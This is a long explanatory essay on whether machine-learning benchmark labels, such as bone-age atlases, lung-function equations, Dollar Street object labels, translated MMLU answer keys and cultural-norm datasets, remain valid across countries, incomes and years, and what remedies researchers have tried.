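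Studies in which people read the X-rays show a similar pattern, so the programs are unlikely to have caused it. *Is the Greulich and Pyle atlas applicable to all ethnicities?* (Alshamrani, Messina and Offiah, 2019) reviewed 49 comparisons of atlas readings with true age. Among Asian boys, bone age was 1.35 years behind true age at seven and half a year ahead at seventeen.

The review supports only part of the Cincinnati result. Girls in its African group, which included African Americans, were 0.37 years ahead of the atlas, but the review found no significant difference for African boys or for white or Hispanic children. By contrast, *Racial Differences in Growth Patterns of Children* found that atlas readings overestimated age in Hispanic and Asian children. It used 1,390 X-rays of normally developing children in Los Angeles, read by two radiologists who did not know the children's ages.

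A British study of 392 X-rays of injured hands, *Applicability of two commonly used bone age assessment methods*, found no significant difference between all ethnic groups combined and white children alone. This is weak evidence against a racial difference, because only 5% of the sample, about 20 children, were African.

### Validations against the atlas alone

Many studies that test bone-age models in new countries compare them only with more atlas readings. In *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation*, Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues (2023) used 714 X-rays from São Paulo to test a model that had come third in the RSNA challenge. Its average error was 7.68 months, compared with 4.38 on the RSNA data. They suggest that Brazilian children may differ from the American children in the training data, but the São Paulo labels were also noisier, since each came from a single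 radiologist. The error did not differ significantly by race, though the sample included only 23 Black patients.

In *Potential of Artificial Intelligence for Bone Age Assessment in Iranian Children and Adolescents*, Lotfi, Abolpour and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on Western data are inaccurate for Iranian children, so they trained a new one on X-rays from two hospitals in Shiraz. Two radiologists labelled the X-rays using the Greulich–Pyle atlas, so the labels still relied on a scale from Ohio.

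*A Study to Evaluate Accuracy and Validity* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2022) compared a locally trained model in Taiwan with three physicians, who also used the atlas. Each physician rated between 28% and 30% of the 368 children as advanced or delayed. If a standard fits a population, only about 5% of healthy children should fall outside two standard deviations. The rate may have been higher because many of these children, who were hospital patients, had growth problems, but the atlas may also fit Taiwanese children badly. Agreement between the model and the physicians can't distinguish between these explanations.

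| Place | X-rays tested | Compared with | Average error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 714 | One radiologist's atlas readings | 7.7 |
| Shiraz | About 80 | Two radiologists' agreed atlas readings | 7.1 (boys), 7.3 (girls) |
| Taiwan | 368 | Three physicians' atlas readings, separately | 7.9 to 10.7 |
| Leipzig | 306 | Average of three experts' atlas readings | 6.0 |
| Leipzig | 1,653 | True age | 11.0 |
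| South Korea, atlas-trained program | 343 and 321 | True age | 10.5 and 11.0 |

The first four rows measure how well a model copies people who use the atlas. This is useful to a hospital that wants to save its radiologists time, but it doesn't show whether the atlas suits the hospital's patients.

### Training on true age instead

One alternative is to use true age as the label instead of an atlas reading. In *Rethinking Greulich and Pyle*, Pan, Baird and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict true age from 15,129 X-rays of injured hands in New York. On 214 X-rays from another hospital, its average error was 11.1 months, compared with 12.9 for a model trained on atlas readings and 14.6 and 16.0 for two radiologists using the atlas. Kim and colleagues got a similar result with 21,036 Korean X-rays. Their model's average errors at two other hospitals were 8.2 and 9.5 months, compared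 with 10.5 and 11.0 for the atlas-trained program.

Cheon argues that a model that doesn't rely on human readings can surpass radiologists. That may be right, but a smaller error against true age is an odd measure of success. A model that guessed every child's age exactly would be no use to a doctor, who already knows the child's age and wants to know whether the bones are ahead of or behind it. A better test would be whether the new bone ages predict something doctors care about, and Kim recommends checking whether they predict adult height.

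Training on true age also introduces a bias of its own. Suppose that an X-ray reveals a child's maturity B exactly, and that B equals true age c plus a random difference. If both are normally distributed, a model that minimises squared error will learn

E[c | B] = μ + k(B − μ), with k = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_d²),

where μ is the average age in the training data, σ_c is the standard deviation of the ages and σ_d is that of the differences. If σ_c is 46 months and σ_d is 14, as in Cincinnati, k is about 0.92. With an average age of twelve, the model will judge a hand typical of a five-year-old to be about seven months too old, and it will make the oldest children too young. Pan and colleagues did find that their model overestimated younger children's ages, though the atlas-trained model did so too. Kim's model tended to underestimate more as children got older.

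Kim also used true age to build a new Korean atlas. For each standard, Kim took X-rays of children within a month of the chosen age and used the atlas-trained program to rank the X-rays by maturity. Four radiologists then chose a representative X-ray from near the middle of the ranking. The old scale could still rank hands by maturity even though its ages did not fit, much as the knee grades discussed earlier could rank one person's two knees.

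A better standard may not replace the old one. Cheon notes that Korean researchers published a national bone-age chart in the 1990s, based on 3,407 X-rays, but that doctors seldom used it. Korean companies later built their software around the Greulich–Pyle atlas.

### Reference equations for lung function

Lung specialists face a similar problem without a date of birth to help them. They measure how much air a patient can blow out in one second and compare it with the volume that an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same sex, age and height. The result is roughly

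z = (measured volume − predicted volume) / standard deviation,

and doctors usually call a result low if z is below −1.645, which is true of about 5% of healthy people.

In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published equations that also use race. They predict a volume about 14% smaller for a Black person than for a white person of the same height and age. The initiative later produced race-neutral equations that give each racial group equal weight, and the American Thoracic Society recommended them in 2023.

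The change relabels patients whose lungs have not changed. For example, the race-specific equations might predict 3.45 litres for a Black man and 4.0 for a white man of the same age and height, while the race-neutral equation predicts 3.7 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.5 litres in every case. If the Black man blows out 2.75 litres, his z-score falls from −1.4 to −1.9, and his result changes from normal to low. If the white man blows out 3.15 litres, his z-score rises from −1.7 to −1.1, and his result changes from low to normal.

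Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Tests* that the new equations could change whether 12.5 million people in the United States count as having impaired breathing. Diagnoses of impairment without obstructed airways could rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

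Supporters of the race-neutral equations argue that the race-specific equations treat a shortfall as normal when it may come from polluted air, poverty or poor nutrition in childhood. Defenders of the race-specific ones reply that some of the difference comes from body proportions, such as the length of the trunk relative to the legs. They worry that the new equations will label healthy Black people as ill and miss disease in white people.

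The test that revealed the fault in the bone-age atlas can't settle this dispute, because race-specific equations pass it by design. They give the average healthy person in each group a z-score of about zero. Their critics object that the average itself may reflect harm. The same objection would apply to a bone-age atlas made for Malawi. Alshamrani and colleagues cite a study of children there that found boys 1.7 years and girls 1.5 years behind the Greulich–Pyle standards. A local atlas would fit these children better, but it would also treat the effects of malnutrition and malaria as normal.

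Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well, so health outcomes don't clearly favour either set. The choice therefore depends heavily on what a result is for. A "low" result may help a Black patient get treatment or disability pay, but it may also keep the same person out of a firefighting job or rule out surgery for lung cancer.

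## Do categories and correct answers hold in other countries?

Bone-age atlases and lung-function equations supply numbers, but most benchmark labels are names of things or answers to questions. These too can suit one country better than another. A family without electricity may keep food cool in a clay pot, and whether a photograph of that pot shows a "refrigerator" depends on the labelling rule. Labels that don't suit a country are a fault in the benchmark, and they lower a model's score there. A model can also score badly without any fault in the benchmark, when all the labels for a country are right but the model learned from few similar examples.

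### Household photographs

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things in people's homes, made to show how life differs between income levels. It records each household's country and monthly income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues used photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries to test five commercial object-recognition services, from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and one network trained on public data. They dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", which left 117 classes of object.

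For each photograph, people judged whether any of a system's top five predictions matched Dollar Street's label. All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. On average, accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, with both amounts adjusted for local prices. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. These results are from February 2019, and the systems are long out of date.

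All six systems misidentified soap photographed in a Nepalese home as food, with predictions that included cheese, bread and burgers. For soap photographed in a British home, their predictions included a soap dispenser and several other bathroom items.

### Why poorer homes were harder

DeVries and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that the same kind of object can look different or appear in an unfamiliar place, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. This is covariate shift, and it makes models less accurate because popular image datasets contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

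Language also affects which images and categories a dataset includes. Most image datasets, like ImageNet, began with a list of English nouns. When DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for the same things in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures. A photograph tagged only in Hindi never enters a dataset built from English searches. Some household items have no English name, so they don't get a category.

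The remaining reason is that the labels in a few Dollar Street classes give an object's function. "Refrigerators" in poorer homes, for instance, may be pots and pans that people use to cool food. A system that outputs "pot" identifies the object correctly but is marked wrong, and training it on more photographs of pots would not help.

Even a few such labels could create a gap in scores between rich and poor homes. Suppose a system recognises 80% of ordinary objects in every home but always fails when the label gives a function. If 2% of the photographs from rich homes and 14% of those from poor homes have such labels, the system will score 78% in rich homes and 69% in poor ones. This gap would be about as large as the one actually observed, although the system recognises ordinary objects equally well in both.

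The judges who compared the guesses with the labels were all in the United States. DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and thought this had very little effect. They may be right, since the judges saw both the photograph and the label. But the judges still had to decide how close a guess must be to count as correct, and someone who cools food in a pot might have been more willing to accept "pot".

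### What people in other regions thought of the labels

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) looked for the visual differences that cause mistakes. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical photographs of the same class and marked how each one differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, colour or texture. They chose texture for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. Roofs and ceilings varied greatly with income, while pens and phones hardly did.

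Accuracy fell three times as much in the quarter of classes that differed most between income levels as in the quarter that differed least. CLIP's accuracy was 25.7% lower in low-income homes than in high-income ones. Texture, darker lighting and partly hidden objects were most strongly associated with mistakes in poorer homes.

This is good evidence that appearance matters, but not that it explains the whole gap. The "typical" photographs were those that a standard network had classified correctly with the most confidence, so photographs unlike them were probably hard for such networks anyway. Reducing one model's reliance on texture also helped only a little, raising accuracy by 4.1% on the low-income photographs marked for texture and by 0.8% overall.

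The annotators could also reject a photograph's label, and did so for 2,476 photographs (18.1%). The labels had come from the households, so the rejections might have reflected regional differences in what counts as, for example, a stove. To test this, Gustafson and colleagues asked 79 people in six countries about the disputed photographs. People from the photograph's own region rejected the label in 49.1% of their judgements, and people from other regions in 46.8%.

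The label "refrigerator" on a cooling pot more likely comes from a list of objects that households had to photograph than from local usage. If "refrigerator" were the usual local word for the pot, people from the region should have defended the label more often. A family without a listed object would have photographed what it used instead. Dollar Street would then be labelling objects by the purpose they serve in each household, and people on every continent find the resulting labels odd when they see only the label and the picture.

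But the test had two weaknesses. The regions were as large as Asia or Africa, so a "local" judge could live thousands of kilometres from the home. The second group also saw only photographs that the first annotators had disputed, so the test would have missed any label that only local people found wrong.

### Asking what an object is for

If the labels record functions, researchers can prompt a model to describe them. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Culture Affordance Atlas* on a later version of Dollar Street, with 38,479 photographs from 63 countries. They used GPT-4o to write a short description of the function behind each of 270 labels, so "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. They also used AI models to name the object in each photograph. One object labelled "bed" was a straw mat, and one labelled "toothpaste", in a home in Malawi, was charcoal.

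GPT-4o judged that the object did not match the label in 38% of cases on average. This probably overestimates how many labels people would reject. A poor caption could produce a false mismatch, and in the 2023 study people disputed only 18% of a smaller set of photographs.

Nwatu and colleagues then tested CLIP on image retrieval. CLIP ranked the whole collection of photographs by how well each one matched a piece of text. If N photographs have the label "bed", recall is the share of the top N that have that label. When the text described the object's function instead of naming the object, the gap in recall between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. For SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, it shrank by 11.

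Both tests used the same photographs and correct answers, and only the request changed. So some of the original gap came from asking for objects by name when the labels recorded what the objects were for.

Overall recall fell, so the gap may have shrunk partly because results for richer homes got worse. When asked for an object that cleans dishes and utensils, for example, CLIP returned pictures of utensils. A prompt that combined the name and the function, such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", raised recall markedly for poorer homes and lowered it slightly for richer ones.

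Other objects have no label to dispute because they are missing from a benchmark's categories. Nwatu and colleagues listed the 100 rarest objects they had identified, including the calabash, and looked for them among the categories of seven well-known image datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 categories included eight of the objects, and 34 were in none of the seven datasets. A benchmark without a calabash category can't measure whether a model recognises calabashes.

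### Image models of 2025 and 2026

Much larger training sets have done little to close the income gap. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained SigLIP models of three sizes on 1, 10 and 100 billion images with accompanying text from the web. They used the same amount of training for each collection. The table gives the disparity in accuracy between income levels on Dollar Street, where lower is better:

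| Model | 1 billion images | 10 billion images | 100 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduces disparities, but on Dollar Street it clearly did so only for the small model. The large model trained on 100 billion images still misclassified 47.4% of Dollar Street photographs, compared with 24.9% of ImageNet photographs.

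The models did learn something from the extra images about how homes differ. After seeing ten examples from each place, the medium model correctly identified where a Dollar Street photograph came from 41.7% of the time if trained on 100 billion images, and 35.9% if trained on 10 billion. Yet its income gap did not shrink. This would be expected if many of the remaining errors came from the labels, though it is also possible that even 100 billion web images include few from very poor homes.

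*STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how image models will perform on new data, found a similar pattern across many models. Those that ranked higher on ImageNet generally ranked higher on Dollar Street too, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the best models improved accuracy more for richer households than for poorer ones. ImageNet is therefore useful for choosing a model for these homes, but a poor guide to how accurate it will be in the poorest ones.

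Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2025) found in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* that adding a country or an income level to the prompt recovered some of the loss on photographs from lower-income homes.

All these models match images with short texts. The strongest chat models of 2026 are far more capable, and one of them might well describe the clay pot as a pot for keeping food cool. A benchmark that accepts only "refrigerator" might still mark that answer wrong.

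### Answer keys in translation

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice. Someone writes the questions and answer options and records the correct answers in a key, and a program counts how often the model's choices match it. To test a model in another language, researchers usually translate the questions and options, by machine or by hand, and keep the original key.

Translating a question and keeping its answer key works well for a question about the boiling point of water. But suppose the question is "Which number should you call in an emergency?" and the keyed answer is 911. A French translation would keep 911 as the correct answer, while someone in France should call 112. The key is wrong there because the question doesn't specify a country and readers have to infer it.

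Other questions are explicitly about one country. MMLU, a widely used test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, includes American history, law and accounting. Its questions on moral scenarios refer to "moral standards in the US". When translated into Hindi or Swahili, these questions keep the same correct answers, but they measure a model's knowledge of the United States, which may matter little to people who use the model in those languages.

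Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how common such questions are. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and recruited 200 annotators. At least three people looked at each question and said whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as culture-specific if at least half of them chose the same kind of knowledge. In total, 28% did:

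| Subject area | Questions | Culture-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |

Among questions that needed knowledge of one culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three-quarters of those concerned the United States. African culture accounted for 1.1% of the culture labels. Among questions that needed knowledge of one region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe.

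Translation also introduces errors. Professional translators changed 38.5% of the machine-translated questions they reviewed in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish.

### How the rankings change

Culture-specific questions can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A gets 80% of the general questions right and 90% of the culture-specific ones, and model B gets 83% and 80%. On a test where 28% of the questions are culture-specific, A scores 82.8% and B scores 82.2%. A student in Nairobi who wants help with physics should still probably choose B, because it does better on the general questions.

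Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 in each language, then compared the whole-sample rankings with rankings on each part. When they left out the culture-specific questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by 3.7 places in total, or about one place each. When they used only the culture-specific questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by 7.3 places in total.

These figures overstate the effect of culture. The general questions make up 72% of the sample they were compared with, so the ranking on those questions was bound to resemble the ranking on the whole sample. There are only 792 culture-specific questions, so scores on them are noisier. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points on these questions and 1.0 on the 2,058 general ones. Ranking the models on a random set of 792 questions would have shown how much the ranking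 changes by chance.

The two parts also cover different subjects. Over 80% of the culture-specific questions come from the humanities and social sciences, while 45% of the others come from science, technology and mathematics. A model that is better at history than at algebra would rank higher on the culture-specific part even without special knowledge of the West.

The models were more accurate on the culture-specific questions than on the rest, apparently because more of those questions were in the humanities, which the models found easier. But in a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind per language, they were less accurate on the culture-specific ones.

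A test can also have correct answers for every country and show that models know less about some countries than others. *ListQA* (2026) asks factual questions based on Wikipedia. The models it tested did worst on questions about Africa and Asia, and better on those about the Americas and Europe. But questions about Africa and Asia made up little of the total, so the overall score mostly hid this gap. The answer key did not cause the gap, and a benchmark could reveal it by reporting each continent's score separately.

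### Answers from people in each country

Researchers can ask local people for the correct answers instead of translating an existing answer key. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to social norms in 16 countries. The benchmark has 3,272 pairs of images that differ in one detail. In one pair, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning. The model must classify what each image shows as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral in the country named, and it gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly.

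The norms came from three earlier text benchmarks, and most of the images came from image generators. The researchers recruited 212 people from the 16 countries. Three people from the relevant country labelled each pair, and they could disagree with the label the researchers had intended. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if a majority agreed on the labels, the two labels differed, and the images matched their descriptions. About 39% of the candidate pairs met these conditions.

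The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% of the pairs right, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%. Random guessing would get 11%. When the models read descriptions instead of seeing the images, GPT-5.2 did best, at 45.3%. So part of the difficulty was seeing the relevant detail, but even with descriptions, every model still misjudged more than half of the pairs. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is a bigger obstacle than seeing.

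Local labels are a clear improvement on a translated answer key, but the majority view of three annotators can easily differ from that of their country. The selection rule also removed pairs on which the three annotators all disagreed, so the benchmark makes norms look more settled than they are. Since the norms came from existing benchmarks, local people could correct an item but could not add a norm that earlier researchers had missed.

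### When a country changes its mind

National surveys avoid the problem of small samples and also show that answers collected in one year can go out of date. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses two long-running international surveys covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. It keeps questions asked of at least 500 people in the same country in two different years, which gives 10,360 pairs of results. The correct answer for each year is the percentage of respondents who chose each option, and the model has to predict these percentages.

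Their measure of distance takes account of the order of the options. With K options, where Fₖ and Gₖ are the shares of people in two sets of results who chose option k or an earlier one, it is

W = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ |Fₖ − Gₖ|.

It is 0 when the results are identical and 1 when everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other.

For example, a survey asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule was a good way to govern the country. The share who chose "very good" rose from 1.0% in 1996 to 13.1% in 2018. The share who chose "very good" or "fairly good" rose from 6.8% to 39.0%, and the share who chose anything but "very bad" rose from 29.9% to 61.2%. The average of the three increases is 25.2 points, which gives a distance of about 0.25.

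An ordinary answer key would not have shown this change, because "very bad" was the most common answer in both years. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs in which opinion had shifted.

Saha and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-5.4, and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey result. For each model, they left out the quarter of questions on which its undated predictions were furthest from any survey result, so as not to confuse a lack of knowledge about a country with a lack of knowledge about change. For all six models, the share of pairs with accurate predictions for both years fell as the change in opinion grew. Where opinion had changed by 0.10 or more, the models were accurate for only one of the two years in over half of the pairs.

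A model that gives the same prediction P for both years must eventually fail in this way, because the distance obeys

W(old, new) ≤ W(P, old) + W(P, new).

A single prediction can be within 0.10 of two results only if they are at most 0.20 apart. Bangladesh's results for 1996 and 2018 were further apart than that, so no single prediction could be accurate for both years. The prompts named the year, but the models made too little use of it. In 80–87% of the pairs in which opinion had shifted, both predictions were closer to the same one of the two results.

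The correct answers in a benchmark of national attitudes depend on the year they describe. A model that accurately describes what Canadians thought about abortion in 1999 would lose marks against an answer key from 2022.

### Preference labels

Developers also use labels to teach chatbots which answers people like. A contractor sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, usually by assuming that

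P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors.

Suppose 70% of the contractors prefer a blunt answer to a more formal one. The reward model trained on their choices will score the blunt answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In a country where only 30% of people prefer bluntness, the difference should be −0.85, but the chatbot will learn to be blunt there too. A test based on new choices by the same contractors wouldn't reveal the problem, because those choices would reflect the same preference for bluntness.

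### Which labels carry over

Many labels hold in other countries. Names of manufactured objects are an easy case because a pen, for example, looks much the same and serves the same purpose everywhere. On GeoDE, a dataset of 40 kinds of object photographed in different parts of the world, the accuracy of the SigLIP models varied between regions by only about 3 to 5 points. The results differ from those on Dollar Street partly because GeoDE compares regions rather than incomes, but its categories also include none of the 100 rare objects that Nwatu and colleagues looked for.

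Labels in science and mathematics hold almost completely in other countries. Medical labels mostly do too, but people may not notice when they don't. The annotators of MMLU found no culture-specific questions in clinical knowledge. They probably wouldn't have flagged a question about normal bone age either, because its wording wouldn't show that the answer was based on data from children in Ohio.

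Labels for what a picture shows carry over to other cultures better than labels for what it means. For *VULCA-BENCH*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected critiques of artworks from eight traditions, written by specialists in each. Models described colours and techniques better than they explained symbolism, history or aesthetics. A model might identify the plum blossoms in a Chinese ink painting but miss that they stand for resilience. The specialists also agreed somewhat less about these deeper aspects (kappa 0.72) than about description (0.80).

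Categories based on function, social norms, public attitudes and preferences carry over least well to other countries. Defenders of a single answer key can reasonably reply that once a question names the country and the year, the answer in some of these cases no longer depends on who reads it. It is as true in Peru as in Tokyo that a gift of four items is considered unlucky in Japan, and anyone can check what Bangladeshis told a survey in 1996. In the terms used earlier, the country and year were missing variables.

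This reply works for facts about what people in a given place think or do. It works less well when a system has to act. A chatbot may have data on how people in two countries prefer to be addressed, but it still has to address a user whose country is unknown.

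## Is more varied data enough, or are new labels needed?

A model that does badly in a new country may need more training examples from that country, or it may need different labels. The four views of a label lead to different remedies. Researchers who think the labels are sound collect more varied inputs and use training methods such as Group DRO, which focuses on the group where the model performs worst. Pluralists ask more people for labels, especially the people a system affects, and keep their answers separate. Researchers who treat labels as proxies look for an outcome that tracks the construct the label is meant to measure, and check the model against that outcome. Researchers who think every ground truth is made for a particular setting want several ground truths for each task, with a record of how people made each one.

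### More varied inputs under the same rule

Suppose a toxicity model learns from labels that follow rule g, and people in a new country judge comments by rule h. If the two rules agree and only the slang is new, adding local comments labelled under g is the right fix, because the model's mistakes come from inputs it has rarely seen. If the rules conflict, more data labelled under g brings the model closer to g, so its error under h approaches P(g ≠ h), the share of local comments on which the rules differ.

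More data can even lower the local score. In the earlier example, a model that was 95% accurate under g scored 96% under h when all its mistakes fell on comments where the rules differed. If training on more data removes those mistakes, the model matches g perfectly but scores 91% under h.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured what a broader range of photographs adds to models that match images with text. Developers often train such models only on web images with English captions. Pouget and colleagues trained three models that way and three on images with captions in any language, which they translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion examples.

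| Test | English captions only (%) | All languages, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, all homes | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Dollar Street, gap between richest and poorest homes (points) | 32.5 | 27.4 |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 |

The income gap shrank by about a sixth, but the ImageNet score fell by two points. Pouget and colleagues avoided that drop by training on the global images first and then briefly on English ones, though they tested only one fairly small model size. Wang and colleagues found that adding more web images also narrowed the gap at that size, but not in larger models. They also found that a common way of cleaning web data, which keeps only images that CLIP scores as matching their captions, made models worse on culturally diverse tests, so developers can lose variety without intending to.

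*GeoDE* (2023), which introduced a dataset of photographs that people were paid to take, describes a similar experiment. The researchers replaced most of a set of 38,353 ImageNet training images with photographs from GeoDE, and accuracy on other GeoDE photographs rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. The gain was 24 points for Africa but also 20 for Europe, so much of it probably came from learning the general look of GeoDE's photographs. On 13 classes from Dollar Street, a fairer test, average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, though it fell for dustbins and stoves.

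Both experiments show that more varied inputs help when the old labels still apply. In the knee X-ray study, including more diverse patients helped because the researchers had also replaced the radiologists' grade with patients' reported pain.

### A few dozen local labels

When the relation between inputs and labels has changed, a model needs some examples of the new relation. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested how much a few such examples help. They used American census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000, had moved in the past year, or had public health insurance. They trained models on data from one state and tested them on data from another, covering 2,550 pairs of places for each task and 7,650 shifts in all.

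They first turned each person's record into plain sentences, such as "The age is 40". They then used a language model to convert each person's sentences into a list of 4,096 numbers, hoping that the model's general knowledge would make up for variables the census leaves out. They trained a small neural network on records from 20,000 people in the first state, then trained it further on records from 32 people in the second. They used records from another 32 people in the second state to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the method used 64 local labels.

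The extra training helped most with public health insurance. It raised macro F1 by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the strongest Y|X shifts. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives both answers equal weight. On those 500 pairs, the method beat XGBoost, a standard tool for tabular data, by 2.2 points.

The method did not reliably fix the problem. For income, using half of the 64 labels for training was only slightly better than using all of them to choose settings. For health insurance, the method came first in only 56% of the pairs that had a clear winner. Adding Wikipedia background on each state's economy helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

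Zeng and colleagues cite a result from Ben-David and colleagues that helps explain why a few labels can adjust a model but can't replace its original training. Suppose local labels make up a share β of all the labels and get a share α of the weight in training. The possible error from differences between the places is proportional to 1 − α, so it shrinks as the local labels get more weight. But the possible error from having a small sample is proportional to

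√(α² / β + (1 − α)² / (1 − β)).

With 32 local labels and 20,000 others, β is about 0.0016. Giving the local labels half the weight makes this quantity 12.5 times as large as weighting every label equally would. A model that relied heavily on 32 people would learn their peculiarities.

Researchers may also have to collect more local data than the 64 labels the method uses, because the 32 people used to choose settings were split equally between the two answers. If one person in five has public insurance, researchers would have to ask roughly 80 people to find 16 who do.

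### Who has to supply the labels

The census labels were useful because they recorded facts about the people who lived in each state. If the British annotators who labelled a toxicity dataset also label new comments from Singapore, the new labels will still reflect what those annotators consider toxic. Training on them will improve the model's grasp of Singaporean slang but not its ability to predict what Singaporeans find abusive.

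Hiring local annotators isn't always enough either. In the Iranian bone-age study, local radiologists used the Ohio atlas to assign the labels, so the children's true ages would have been a better test of whether the atlas suited those children.

Dollar Street's labels came from the households themselves. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) took an image model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on some of Dollar Street's photographs and labels. Accuracy on the remaining photographs rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between the best and worst regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5.

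Some of this gain must come from learning which categories Dollar Street uses, since the original model chose among ImageNet's 1,000 instead. But accuracy on GeoDE, which has different classes, also rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap between regions fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. The retrained model probably learned something useful about ordinary homes, but it probably also learned to label a cooling pot a refrigerator. That improves its score on Dollar Street, even though people from the same regions often reject such labels.

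### Building ImageNet's test set again

Researchers can rebuild a test to find out how much a score depends on the choices made in building it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, one of ImageNet's main sources, at around the same time as the originals, and copied the original instructions for crowdworkers. At least ten workers judged whether each picture contained a given object.

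They then made three test sets of 10,000 images from the same pool, changing only how often workers had to select an image for it to be included. They also checked the images by hand and removed those with wrong labels.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 |
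| At least 70% of workers selected each image | 85% | −3.2 |
| The images selected most often in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

The labels were correct in all three sets, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. Accuracy varied by roughly the same amount among the neural networks tested, excluding a few of the oldest and weakest.

The ranking of the models hardly moved. On the set that matched the original selection rates, the model that had been first came third, and one that had been fourth came first. Most of the others stayed close to their old positions, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

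new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that led another by ten points on the old test would lead by about eleven on the new one. This is good evidence that years of competition on ImageNet produced real improvements. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost most of their lead.

Högberg and colleagues want this kind of comparison to become standard practice. But Recht and colleagues mainly changed the test images. They kept ImageNet's categories and its practice of accepting one label per image, so their test can't reveal a fault in either. To test the labelling rule, researchers have to label the same images in a different way, as Tsipras and colleagues did when they asked workers to name every object in a picture.

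### Why the top-ranked model may still be unfit

Miller's thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), reports that the pattern is common. It covers more than 100,000 models and 60 kinds of shift in images and text. In most cases, scores fell by similar amounts for all models, and old scores predicted new ones linearly. A hospital choosing between two models can therefore often trust a ranking from elsewhere, but the ranking doesn't show whether the better model is good enough to use.

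Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why rankings might survive. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers every score, but the classifier with the larger s scores higher however hard the test is. This assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers and that the correct answers stay the same.

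A new labelling rule can break that assumption. In the toxicity example, the model that reproduces rule g perfectly scores 100% under g, and the other model scores 95%. Under h, the new country's rule, the first model scores 91% and the other 96%, so choosing by benchmark score would give the new country the less accurate model.

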